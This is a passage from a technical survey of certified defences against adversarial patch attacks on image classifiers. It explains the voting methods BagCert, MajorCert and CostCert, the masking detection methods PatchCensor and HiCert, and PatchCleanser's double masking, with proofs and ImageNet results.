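Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, returned to plain votes but produced them in a single run of the network, which they trained so that the correct class would win by a certifiable margin. In their system, BagCert, a step function gives every class a score of 0 or 1 at each grid position, so no position can dominate the total. The step function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, which would stop the network from learning, so during training they use the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

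BagCert derives its training loss directly from the voting rule. Suppose the patch affects r positions, with r equally likely to be anything from 0 to R. If the true class leads by L votes, the rule certifies every r below L/2, which is a share L/(2R) of the cases until L reaches 2R. The loss therefore rewards a larger lead only up to a chosen margin.

The 2Δ rule can also be tightened without retraining. It assumes that every touched fragment switches its vote from the top class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. But if a fragment already voted for the runner-up, changing its vote can't reduce the lead further. Metzen and Yatsura therefore check each patch position separately. If the patch touches Δ fragments, the top class must lead by more than Δ votes among the untouched ones, because the attacker can at most give all Δ touched votes to one rival.

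Suppose 23 strips of a CIFAR-10 image vote for the top class and 9 for the runner-up. The lead of 14 falls short of the 16 that the simple rule requires. But if every run of eight neighbouring strips contains at least two of the runner-up's votes, a patch leaves at least 17 votes for the top class untouched and at most 7 for the runner-up. Even if all eight touched votes go to the runner-up, it has only 15 and the top class still wins. If the runner-up's nine votes were bunched together, a patch elsewhere could switch eight votes from the top class to the runner-up, which would then win by 17 to 15.

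Checking by position raised BagCert's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points and left clean accuracy unchanged. The best version, with a receptive field of 7 × 7 pixels, certified 60% of images against 5 × 5 patches with a clean accuracy of 86%. It processed all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 788 seconds for voting over blocks and 28 for voting over strips. On ImageNet, the simple rule certified 18.9% of images and the check by position certified 22.9%, still below the 26.0% for PatchGuard's later version.

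BagCert has a clearer advantage when the patch is not square. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high has about the same area as a 5 × 5 square but touches 24 + 4 − 1 = 27 of the 32 vertical strips. Certification would require a lead of more than 54 votes, which is impossible with 32 strips. A 12 × 2 patch touches 15, so the vote must be almost unanimous. Metzen and Yatsura found that strip voting certified close to 0% of images against both shapes, while BagCert certified at least 40% for every 24-pixel rectangle. They argue that an attacker has no reason to prefer squares, and do not regard strip voting as a general defence against patches. Their reservation also applies to later strip-based methods, most of which report results only for squares.

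### Vision transformers

The largest gain in this family came from using a vision transformer as the base classifier. A vision transformer divides the image into small squares, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. Salman and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's vote over strips and compared vision transformers with convolutional networks of similar size. They started with models already trained on complete photographs and trained them further on strips.

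The results below are for ImageNet, with strips 19 pixels wide and patches of 32 × 32 pixels. WRN-101-2 is a wide, deep convolutional network, ViT-S is a small transformer, and ViT-B is a medium-sized transformer. The times are for voting on 1,024 images.

| Base classifier | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, voting | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 150 s |
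| ViT-S | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14 s |
| WRN-101-2 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% | 695 s |
| ViT-B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 32 s |

The transformers labelled individual strips more accurately, with ViT-S ahead of ResNet-50 by up to 12 points. More accurate votes produce larger leads. Salman and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention, which can connect distant visible parts of a strip from the first layer. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring areas step by step and also processes the blank pixels. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate it. Part of the gap came from strip width. Training and testing ResNet-50 with strips of 37 pixels raised its certified accuracy from 18% to 27%, about 6 points below the small transformer.

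The method saves time because a transformer can leave out the blank tokens. A 224 × 224 image has 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, but a strip 19 pixels wide overlaps only two or three columns of them, so only 28 or 42 tokens contain any of the picture. The others can be dropped because each remaining token still carries its position. With 28 tokens, comparing tokens with one another takes 1/49 as much computation as with all 196, and the remaining steps take 1/7 as much. Leaving out the blank tokens had almost no effect on accuracy.

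Using only every tenth strip reduces computation further by cutting the number of votes from 224 to 23. ViT-B then took 3.2 seconds for the 1,024 images, about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy was 68.3% and its certified accuracy was 36.9%.

The 36.9% may be slightly too high, because some patches may touch more strips than the calculation assumes. When strips start every s pixels, a patch should touch at most ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉ of them, which is 5 here. (The formula printed in the paper has s where b should be, but the published results fit the correct version.) However, 224 is not a multiple of 10, and the last strip starts at pixel 220. If that strip wraps round the edge, as the paper describes, it overlaps the strip starting at pixel 0 more than usual. A patch whose left edge lies between pixels 9 and 14 then touches six strips, which raises the required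 lead from more than 10 votes to more than 12. The results that use all 224 strips do not have this problem.

Salman and colleagues also tried square blocks, which would handle wide patches better. Using every possible block would require 50,176 votes per image, so they mostly spaced the blocks out. Blocks gave up to 5 percentage points lower certified accuracy against square patches than strips did.

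### Combining rows, columns and blocks

Votes over rows, columns and blocks have different weak points, so a defence can use all three. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) does this in a system called MajorCert. One classifier votes over horizontal rows, another over vertical columns and a third over blocks. Each vote produces a label, and MajorCert outputs the majority label.

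MajorCert checks the majority of the three votes separately at each patch position, because a single patch has to defeat the majority from one position. This is a weaker requirement than having two of the three votes safe against every patch. For each position, MajorCert lists the labels that each vote could produce, using upper and lower limits on the votes as in the check by position. It then checks every combination of these labels. If the majority is the original label in every combination, no patch at that position can change the answer, since the attacked image must produce one of the combinations. The image is certified if this holds at all positions.

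Suppose a patch near the top of an image could overturn the vote over rows, and one near the left edge could overturn the vote over columns. In either position, the other two votes still agree on the original label, so the prediction doesn't change. The prediction can also stay the same when a patch can overturn two votes at once, if it can push them only towards different wrong labels and the tie-break favours the original.

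On CIFAR-10, MajorCert certified 57.8% of images against 5 × 5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 88.1%. In the same experiments, PatchGuard's masking applied to strips certified 57.2%, with a clean accuracy of 84.5%, so MajorCert's gain was mostly in clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe their average improvement in certified accuracy over plain voting as 11 times PatchGuard's, but the two improvements were only 1.1 and 0.1 percentage points. MajorCert also needed 1,088 votes per image: 32 from rows, 32 from columns and 1,024 from blocks.

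### Keeping the correct label among the top k

Some applications, such as a shopping app that suggests products from a photograph, show several answers. For these, a weaker certificate may be enough, one guaranteeing that the correct label stays among the k classes with the most votes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* that earlier methods greatly overestimated what the attacker could do in this setting.

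In one example, 9 of 17 fragments vote for panda, 4 for dog and 4 for cat. The patch touches three fragments, all of which had voted for panda. Panda keeps 6 votes, and the attacker can raise either dog or cat to 7. Panda still stays in the top two, because the attacker controls only three votes. Putting both rivals ahead of panda would take six, and even bringing both level with it would take four. Earlier methods compared panda with each rival separately, found that each could overtake it and concluded that panda might fall to third place.

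The resulting method, CostCert, applies this reasoning to any number of classes. For a given patch position, let a_c be the number of untouched fragments that vote for class c, and let y be the correct label. To push y out of the top k, at least k other classes must reach a_y votes. Suppose q of them already have that many, with q smaller than k. The attacker must then raise k − q more, and each needs at least a_y − a_c additional votes. The total is smallest for the k − q classes closest behind y. If that total exceeds Δ, the attack fails, because each touched fragment supplies only one vote. CostCert issues a certificate if this holds at every position. The argument requires each fragment to vote for a single class, so it does not cover Levine and Feizi's version in which a fragment can support several.

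For k = 1, the condition reduces to BagCert's check by position, so CostCert has no advantage, but a difference appears as k grows. These results are for ImageNet with 32 × 32 patches, with all three methods using the same ViT-B transformer and strips 19 pixels wide. The clean accuracy figures are for CostCert and separate comparisons; PatchGuard's were 1 to 3 points lower.

| Labels returned (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified, separate comparisons | Certified, PatchGuard | Certified, CostCert |
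|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 47.2% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 49.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

The difference is much greater for large patches. A 96 × 96 patch touches 114 of the 224 strips and leaves 110. Even if all 110 vote for the correct label, the attacker can give 114 votes to one rival and win. A method that considers each rival separately must treat all 999 wrong classes as able to beat the correct label, so it cannot give a useful certificate. But the attacker would need 220 votes to bring two rivals level with the correct label, so that label is certain to stay in the top two. For k = 5 and k = 10, Zhou and colleagues certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images against patches of this size on three datasets, while the two older methods certified none. Such a guarantee is more useful to a shopper choosing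 from five suggested products than to a car that has to act on one reading of a road sign.

### Why clean accuracy stays near 70%

ViT-B labels 81.8% of ImageNet correctly without a defence and about 70% with a vote over narrow strips. A strip 19 pixels wide contains 8.5% of the picture, and many such strips miss the object or show only a sliver of it. Salman and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% by widening the strips to 37 pixels at test time. The lead in votes required for certification rose from more than 100 to more than 136, but the votes were more accurate, and certified accuracy stayed at 38%.

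The voting rule limits how wide the strips can be. A lead can't exceed the number of strips, so 2Δ = 2(m + b − 1) must be less than w, where m is the patch width, b the strip width and w the image width. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, strips wider than 80 pixels can't certify the prediction even when the vote is unanimous. The check by position has the same limit, since the untouched strips must outnumber the touched ones. Each vote can therefore use little more than a third of the image, although the patch covers only 2% of it. PatchCleanser avoids this restriction by hiding a small area at a time and leaving the rest visible.

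## Raising an alarm when masked predictions disagree, 2020-2025

Masking defences show the base classifier almost the whole image at once. They make several copies of the image, hide one small square in each, and compare the copies' labels with that of the complete image. Any disagreement sets off an alarm. The squares are placed so that at least one copy hides the patch completely, wherever it is, so the attacker cannot influence that copy's label.

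### Building a covering mask set

A set of masks is a covering mask set if, for every region the attacker may change, at least one mask hides that region completely. Xiang and colleagues gave a recipe for square patches that later work often uses. It treats each axis of the image separately. Let n be the side of the image, p the side of the patch and k the number of mask positions along each axis. The positions are s pixels apart and each mask has side q, where

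s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and q = p + s − 1.

A mask that starts at pixel a hides every patch that starts between a and a + q − p, which equals a + s − 1. Each mask therefore covers s consecutive patch positions, and the next mask starts right after them. A patch has n − p + 1 possible positions along the axis, and the k masks together cover at least that many. If the last mask would run off the image, it starts at pixel n − q instead.

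Take a 224 × 224 image, a 32 × 32 patch and six mask positions per axis. The patch has 193 possible positions along each axis, so the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width q is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The first covers patches that start at pixels 0 to 32, the second covers those that start at 33 to 65, and the pattern continues to the fifth, which covers starts up to 164. The sixth covers starts from 160 to 192, the last possible position. Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 square masks. At least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is, because some horizontal position covers its full width and some vertical position covers its full height.

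Each of these masks hides 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch. The remaining 92% is visible, compared with 8.5% for a 19-pixel-wide strip like those in the voting defences. With three positions per axis, nine masks are enough, but each is 96 pixels wide and hides 18%. Masks the size of the patch would each hide only 2%, but the defence would need 37,249 of them.

### Why the alarm must sound

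Let f be the base classifier. For a received image x̂, the defence returns f(x̂) unless some masked copy x̂ ⊙ m has a different label, in which case it raises an alarm. A clean image x with correct label y gets a certificate if

f(x ⊙ m) = y for every mask m in the covering set.

Suppose the attacker turns x into x′ by changing region P. Some mask m hides all of P, so x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m, and the classifier still gives this masked copy the label y. If f(x′) = y, the attack has failed; otherwise, f(x′) differs from that copy's label and the alarm is raised. This holds even if the attacker controls the labels of all 35 other copies.

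This method needs only one masked copy that the attacker cannot affect, whereas voting needs most fragments to be unaffected. However, it can certify an image only if the classifier labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly. Erase-and-check, a later defence for language-model prompts, uses the same approach but deletes words instead of masking parts of an image.

### The first detection defences

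*Minority Reports Defense* introduced certified detection of patches in 2020, with an alarm rule that tolerates some disagreement between masked predictions. For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the defence slides a 7 × 7 mask over the image one pixel at a time, producing 676 masked copies. Because the mask is two pixels wider than the patch, a 3 × 3 block of neighbouring mask positions hides any given patch. Each block votes for a class if the classifier's average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. The alarm sounds if two blocks vote for different classes. The certificate requires every block to vote for the correct class, since the attacker cannot change the vote of the block that hides the patch.

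A single misclassified copy therefore no longer raises an alarm. A higher τ makes more blocks abstain and prevents more false alarms, but even one abstention rules out a certificate, because the patch might be there. The defence certified 77.6% of the images at one setting, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%, and 43.8% at another, with a clean accuracy of 92.4%. The network alone reached 92.5%. It had been trained on masked images, and the defence hardly worked without this training.

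The number of copies made the method impractical for photographs. Han, Xu and colleagues calculated in *ScaleCert* (2021) that a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image would require 36,481 runs of the network, taking about 49 seconds per image on a V100 graphics processor.

PatchGuard++, which Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal proposed in 2021, hides windows of BagNet's local features instead of pixels, so the network computes the features only once. A masked prediction sets off the alarm only if it disagrees with the overall label with confidence above τ. A clean image is certified if every masked prediction is correct with confidence above τ. The prediction that hides the patch then keeps its label and confidence under attack, so it sets off the alarm if the attack changes the overall label. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) lists certified accuracies for this method of 28.0% to 39.0% on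 ImageNet with 2% patches, depending on τ. BagNet itself labels only 63% of the images correctly.

Han and colleagues kept an ordinary ResNet-50 and reduced the number of masks to test. In their experiments, patches worked by producing a tight cluster of very strong values in the first layer. Their method, ScaleCert, keeps only the strongest 10–20% of positions in an early layer. It then traces which part of the image can influence those positions, and tests only masks that overlap this part. Merging neighbouring masks leaves fewer than 100. ScaleCert certified 55.4% of ImageNet images against 2% patches and 60.4%, the figure in the paper's abstract, against 1% patches.

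ScaleCert's guarantee is less secure than the others. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* classes it as not deterministic because an attacker could still break the pruning strategy. The published proof also leaves out the merging step. It assumes that a 3 × 3 group of masks hides the patch, but merging replaces such groups with fewer, larger masks. A complete proof would have to show that the alarm rule still works with the merged masks and that certification tests those same masks on the clean image.

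### Hiding tokens in a vision transformer

Huang and colleagues returned to the simple rule that any disagreement sets off the alarm, and used a vision transformer as the base classifier. Their method, PatchCensor, hides tokens by preventing the rest of the network from attending to them. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three 16-pixel tokens in each direction, so the masks are blocks of 3 × 3 tokens. On a grid of 14 × 14 tokens, such a block has 12 × 12 = 144 possible positions.

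Transformers work well even when tokens are missing, and PatchCensor certified 67.2% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, using a standard pretrained model with no further training. Fine-tuning on images with missing blocks raised this to 69.4%. A similar defence with a fine-tuned ResNet-50 certified 56.3%. On a sample of 1,000 images, the smallest of three transformers had both the highest certified accuracy and the shortest running time.

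Fine-tuning helped more with German road signs, where it raised certified accuracy from 40.9% to 70.3%. These signs fill most of the picture, so a mask is likely to hide part of one.

ViP, which Li, Zhang and Xie published in 2022, applies the same rule to a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learned from images with large parts missing. ViP certified 74.6% of ImageNet images.

Under all these rules an attacker can set off the alarm at will, because any patch that changes the label of a certified image triggers it. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by comparing the labels from two different recovery defences and returning the first defence's label. If both defences are guaranteed to return the correct label whatever the patch contains, the attacker cannot make them disagree. If a patch can make either defence return a wrong label but can never make both return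 the same wrong label, their disagreement reveals the attack. CrossCert refines these two conditions into separate certificates. The stronger certificate, called unwavering certification, guarantees the correct label with no alarm and covered up to 44.68% of ImageNet images. The ordinary detection certificate covered 64.8%, fewer than PatchCensor or ViP, and running two recovery defences makes the method much slower.

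These are the best published ImageNet results for patches covering 2% of the image:

| Method | Base network | Accuracy of the network, ignoring alarms | Certified detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ | BagNet | 63.0% | 39.0% |
| ScaleCert | Pruned ResNet-50 | about 74% | 55.4% |
| PatchCensor | Vision transformer | 82.7% | 69.4% |
| ViP | Masked autoencoder | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| CrossCert | Vision transformer | 81.7% | 64.8% |

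Much of the progress came from better base networks. When both rules used a masked autoencoder as the base network, PatchGuard++ certified 61.4% and the plain rule 69.3%.

### Attacks that leave no disagreement

The certificate applies to the clean image, so agreement among all the masked copies of a received image does not prove that the image is unaltered. Huang and colleagues found an ImageNet photograph of a mud turtle for which 69 masked predictions were "mud turtle" and 53 were "terrapin". This disagreement ruled out a certificate and would have set off an alarm. After they added a patch, all 122 predictions were "terrapin" and the altered image passed the check. The copies that hid the patch had already been misclassified as "terrapin", so the attacker only had to change the predictions for copies where the patch was visible.

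Huang and colleagues regard certified accuracy as a statistical guarantee for images similar to the test set. That is reasonable if the attacker cannot choose the image, but an attacker who can will pick one without a certificate. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* reports attacks in which a 32 × 32 patch could remove the disagreement between masked predictions for almost every ImageNet photograph that the plain rule had failed to certify. Certified accuracy is therefore close to true robustness for this rule on ImageNet.

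### Counting false alarms

An unaltered image sets off a false alarm when the classifier misclassifies one of its masked copies. *Minority Reports Defense* counts false alarms as errors when computing clean accuracy. ScaleCert's clean accuracy of 58.5% apparently also treats them as errors, since the pruned network alone labels about 74% of the images correctly. PatchCensor's published clean accuracy of 81.8% is the transformer's accuracy with alarms ignored.

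The missing figure can be calculated for the plain rule. An unaltered image gets the correct label without an alarm exactly when f(x) and the predictions on all the masked copies are correct. These are also the images that count towards certified accuracy. If false alarms count as errors, PatchCensor's clean accuracy without fine-tuning is therefore 67.2%, the same as its certified accuracy. The difference from 81.8% is entirely due to false alarms on images that the network labels correctly.

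### Certifying images whose masked copies disagree

The plain rule cannot certify an image if the model mislabels even one masked copy, which excludes nearly all misclassified images. A masked autoencoder misclassified 8,751 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, and it classified every masked copy correctly for only one of those.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* introduced HiCert in December 2025, which can certify many of these images. HiCert allows wrong labels among the masked copies of the clean image as long as the classifier's confidence in each of them is below a threshold τ. To compensate, its alarm rule is stricter, and it accepts a received image only if every masked copy agrees with the overall label and has a confidence of at least τ.

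Suppose a classifier reads a 50 km/h sign correctly but labels a few masked copies "100" with confidence of at most 0.6, and τ is 0.8. An attacker then adds a patch that makes the classifier read the complete image as "100". At least one mask hides the patch, so the copy with that mask keeps the label and confidence it had before the attack. If its label is anything other than "100", it disagrees with the label for the complete image and the alarm sounds. If its label is "100", it agrees, but the alarm still sounds because its confidence is at most 0.6, which is below τ.

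The same argument applies to misclassified images. An attacker can choose to change nothing, so a certified image that the model misclassifies must set off the alarm even when unaltered.

The network labelled 82.5% of ImageNet images correctly. With τ at 0.8, HiCert certified almost all of these (82.0% of all images), plus another 11.9% that the network labelled wrongly. On German road signs, HiCert's certified accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 74.3% for the plain rule. The images HiCert still could not certify at a threshold of 0.9 mostly showed objects of two different classes, or an object that looked like something else when partly hidden.

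The drawback of these results is false alarms. The table compares three rules on ImageNet, using the same masked autoencoder, 36 masks and 32 × 32 patches for each. All figures are shares of the whole test set.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Correct label, no alarm | Correct label, false alarm | Wrong label, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 82.0% | 0.5% | 17.2% |
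| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 77.9% | 4.6% | 14.1% |
| Plain rule | 69.3% | 69.3% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 21.1% | 3.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 40.1% | 1.1% |

At the same confidence threshold τ, PatchGuard++'s certification rate equals HiCert's no-alarm rate, and vice versa. PatchGuard++ certifies an image if all its masked copies are classified correctly with high confidence, and HiCert raises no alarm under the same condition. HiCert certifies a correctly labelled image as long as every misclassified masked copy has low confidence, which is also the condition under which PatchGuard++ raises no alarm. HiCert therefore moves further along an existing trade-off, certifying more images but raising more false alarms. At τ = 1 it would certify every image and raise an alarm on every image.

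At the setting where HiCert reaches a certified accuracy of 82.0%, it raises an alarm on nearly half of the unaltered images that the network labels correctly, so the 82.0% is not the share of images the system can use. In exchange, only 2.5% of the images that pass without an alarm have the wrong label, compared with 8.7% under the plain rule. The frequent alarms may be acceptable at a security checkpoint, where an alarm means a closer look and the main concern is that nothing dangerous gets through.

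### Detection compared with recovery

Detection needs one run of the network for each mask and one for the complete image, or 37 runs in the example above. Recovery by double masking starts with the same masked copies but has to add a second mask when the predictions on them disagree.

Detection can also handle patches too large for a vote over strips. PatchCensor certified 45.6% of ImageNet images against patches covering a quarter of the image, although more than half of the unaltered images set off an alarm.

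Detection also does better on small objects, because most fragments of the image don't contain them. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 20 pixels across and filled the rest of the frame with padding. PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%, PatchGuard's from 53.2% to 10.8%, and strip voting's from 51.9% to 1.0%.

The advantage over double masking, which also leaves most of the image visible, is much smaller. On ImageNet with 2% patches, Xiang and colleagues certified recovery for 62.1% of images, with 83.9% clean accuracy. PatchCensor's 67.2% without fine-tuning is only five points higher, and its clean accuracy is 17 points lower if false alarms count as errors. The comparison is rough because the two defences used different networks.

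Where no person can check the image, the main argument for recovery is still that an attacker can force an alarm. Taking several pictures in quick succession, as the HiCert paper suggests, may help with accidental false alarms, but a sticker put on a road sign to force an alarm will appear in every picture.

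## Hiding the patch with two rounds of masks, 2021-2022

A defence that returns the correct label instead of an alarm has to choose which masked copy's label to use when the labels differ. PatchCleanser, from Xiang and colleagues, does this by adding a second mask. It starts with the same masked copies as the detection defences, so there is at least one label that the attacker can't influence, but the attacker may control all the others.

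### Why one round is not enough

Suppose the defence has one label for each mask. The mask over region P gives "dog", and all the others, including the mask over region Q, give "cat". The image may show a dog with a patch at P, in which case only the mask over P hides the patch and the attacker has changed every other label to "cat". But it may also show a cat with a patch at Q, in which case the attacker has changed only the label for the copy with P masked. A majority vote would get the dog wrong, and choosing the minority label would get the cat wrong. Any rule that uses only the labels must fail in one of the two cases, because the labels are the same in both.

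Correct labels under single masks are enough to certify detection of a patch, but not recovery of the original label. Suppose two photographs show the same lawn, one with dogs at P and Q and the other with cats at P and Q. If the animals are too far apart for one mask to hide both, a good classifier labels both photographs correctly whichever single mask is applied. One attacker pastes a cat over the dog at P in the first photograph, and another pastes a dog over the cat at Q in the second. Both attacks produce the same image, with a cat at P and a dog at Q. A defence can return only one label for that image, so it can't recover the original label in both cases.

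A second mask makes it possible to hide both P and Q, so nothing the attacker wrote remains visible, whichever region held the patch. The classifier therefore gives this copy the label it would give the original photograph with the same two regions hidden. If it labels the original correctly under every pair of masks, the answer is "dog" for the patched dog and "cat" for the patched cat. With P and Q hidden, the two lawn photographs show the same empty lawn. The classifier can give that image only one label, so at most one of the photographs can meet this condition and get a certificate.

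### The algorithm

Let M be the covering mask set, f the base classifier and x̂ the received image. PatchCleanser works as follows:

1. Label the copy x̂ ⊙ m for every mask m in M. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Every mask whose copy has a different label is a dissenting mask.
3. For each dissenting mask d, label x̂ ⊙ d ⊙ m for every m in M. If all these labels agree, return that label and stop. If they don't, discard d and try the next dissenting mask.
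4. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

In step 3, one of the second masks is d itself. Applying d again hides nothing new, so if the labels agree, they match the first-round label for d.

Xiang and Mittal, in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, illustrate the method with a patched photograph of a dog. The classifier labels masked copies of the photograph "dog", "cat" or "fox". Suppose there are 36 masks, and 33 copies are labelled "cat", two "fox" and one "dog". Because "cat" is the most common label, the three masks that give other labels are dissenting masks. The defence first tries a "fox" mask, which leaves at least part of the patch visible. When second masks are added, 35 of the 36 still give "fox", but the one that hides the patch gives "dog", so the defence discards the "fox" mask. The other "fox" mask fails in the same way.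 The "dog" mask hides the patch, so the second masks only cover a little more of an unaltered picture. All 36 labels are "dog", and the defence returns "dog" although only one of the 36 first-round labels was correct.

Step 4 also helps on clean images. One mask may hide the dog's head, so that the classifier labels that copy "fox". If adding any second mask changes that label, the defence discards it and returns "dog".

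### The proof

The certificate requires correct labels on the clean image x under all pairs of masks:

f(x ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = y for every m and m′ in M.

The two masks may be the same, so the condition also covers each mask used alone. Xiang and colleagues proved that if the condition holds, PatchCleanser returns y for every x′ in A(x).

Let m\* be a mask that hides the whole patch. Then x′ ⊙ m\* = x ⊙ m\*, and the two images remain identical under any further mask. Every copy of x′ that includes m\* among its masks therefore has the label y. The algorithm can return a label in three places:

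- In step 1, all the first-round labels agree. One of them comes from m\* and is y, so the defence returns y.
- In step 3, all the labels for some dissenting mask d agree. One of the second masks is m\*, and that copy has the label y. The defence again returns y.
- In step 4, every dissenting mask has failed. If the most common label were not y, m\* would be a dissenting mask. All its second-round labels would be y, so it would have passed in step 3. The most common label must therefore be y.

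The proof holds regardless of how f works or how many other copies the attacker controls. It uses only the pairs that contain m\*. If f classifies the clean image correctly under all of those pairs, no patch that fits inside m\* can change the label, even if f fails on other pairs. *PatchDEMUX*, an extension to images with several labels, uses this finer version of the result.

### What certification and use cost

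By Saxena and colleagues' count, certification with 36 masks needs 666 predictions, 36 with one mask applied and 630 with two. A single wrong label rules out the certificate. In use, the defence needs only 36 predictions when all the first-round labels agree, but an attacker can push the number towards 666 by making many masks give dissenting labels.

Xiang and colleagues also give a second round that needs less computation and applies the argument about P and Q directly. The defence keeps one mask as its candidate and picks a challenger whose copy has a different label. It then hides both regions at once. If the new label matches the challenger's, the defence discards the candidate and the challenger takes its place. Otherwise, it discards the challenger. It repeats this until all the remaining masks have the same label.

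The certificate is the same as before. Any copy masked with m\* has the label y, so m\* never loses to a mask with a different label. Each comparison removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 35 comparisons and 71 predictions. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because a wrong label on an unaltered image can survive by winning one comparison, whereas the original algorithm accepts a dissenting mask's label only if all 36 second-round labels agree.

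### Results on ImageNet

PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer as the base classifier and 36 masks, certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the pixels. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. The table compares it with voting defences and Clipped BagNet. The accuracies come from Xiang and colleagues and from *PatchCURE* (2023), which also measured the speeds on one graphics processor.

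| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | 2.1 |
| ECViT (strip voting, vision transformer) | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.3 |
| Salman and colleagues (strip voting, vision transformer) | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181 |
| Levine and Feizi (strip voting) | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
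| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 182 |

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was higher than PatchGuard's accuracy on images that had not been attacked. Part of this lead might come from the base network, which was trained on a larger image collection as well as ImageNet. But when *PatchCURE* repeated the test without the extra data, clean accuracy was still 82.5% and certified accuracy 61.1%. With a ResNet in place of the transformer, Xiang and colleagues certified 53.0% of images, twice as many as PatchGuard.

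PatchCleanser's main drawback is that it is slow. The undefended transformer processed 192 images per second, about 90 times as many as PatchCleanser. By *PatchCURE*'s estimate, the defence used about 68 times as much computation per clean image as the network alone. The first round accounts for about 36 of those 68, and the rest presumably comes from running the second round on clean images whose masked copies the network classified differently from one another.

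The second mask also reduces how many images can be certified. Using the same network and masks for detection, Xiang and colleagues certified up to 74.3% of the images, 12 points more than with recovery, but at that setting every false alarm lowers clean accuracy. When they adjusted the detection rule to reach a clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified only about 60%. Recovery therefore loses little certified accuracy compared with detection if the system must also work on clean images.

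Certified accuracy was also fairly close to accuracy under attack. PatchCleanser certified 63.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Its accuracy was 77.2% under an attack that tried one patch position and 69.9% under a stronger attack that tried ten. The undefended network scored 1.7% and 0% under the same attacks. True robustness on these images is therefore between 63.6% and 69.9%. The attacks targeted the undefended network, so one aimed at PatchCleanser might narrow this range.

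Certification depends heavily on how well the network recognises partly hidden objects. Xiang and colleagues trained their networks on images with two 128 × 128 squares blanked out at random. On ImageNet, this raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0%, but the transformer's by less than three percentage points. On photographs of house numbers, where a mask can easily hide a digit, the ResNet's certified accuracy rose from 0.9% to 65.3%. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained on the masks that cause the largest errors instead of random ones.

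Results also vary between classes. PatchCleanser certified every hamster test image but only 4% of those showing an Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed. Small objects tend to do worse because the patch or a mask can hide them completely. The Appenzeller may do badly because it resembles other Swiss breeds in ImageNet, so hiding a small distinguishing feature could change the label.

### The number of masks and the assumed patch size

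Using fewer masks saves time, but each must be larger. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, any two of the 36 masks hide at most 16% of the image. With only four masks, each must be 128 pixels wide, and two of them can hide 63%.

On 5,000 ImageNet images, reducing the number of masks from 36 to four cut the average time per image from 672 to 79 milliseconds. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Certified accuracy rises steeply with the first few additional masks and then levels off. *CertMask*, a 2025 defence, revisits the choice of masks.

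The defender must also choose a patch size in advance, and the guarantee can fail if the real patch is even one pixel wider. With masks 64 pixels wide and spaced 33 pixels apart, the first covers columns 0 to 63 and the second covers columns 33 to 96. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at column 32 ends at column 64, so neither mask hides it completely.

Overestimating the patch size is safe, but it means fewer images can be certified. If the defender prepares for a 64 × 64 patch, four times the area of a 32 × 32 one, certified accuracy is 46.1% and clean accuracy hardly changes. The certificate depends only on the masks, so the 46.1% holds whether the actual patch is 32 × 32 or 64 × 64. Against 112 × 112 patches, which cover a quarter of the picture, PatchCleanser certified 20.5% of images with a clean accuracy above 80%.

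### Other shapes and several patches

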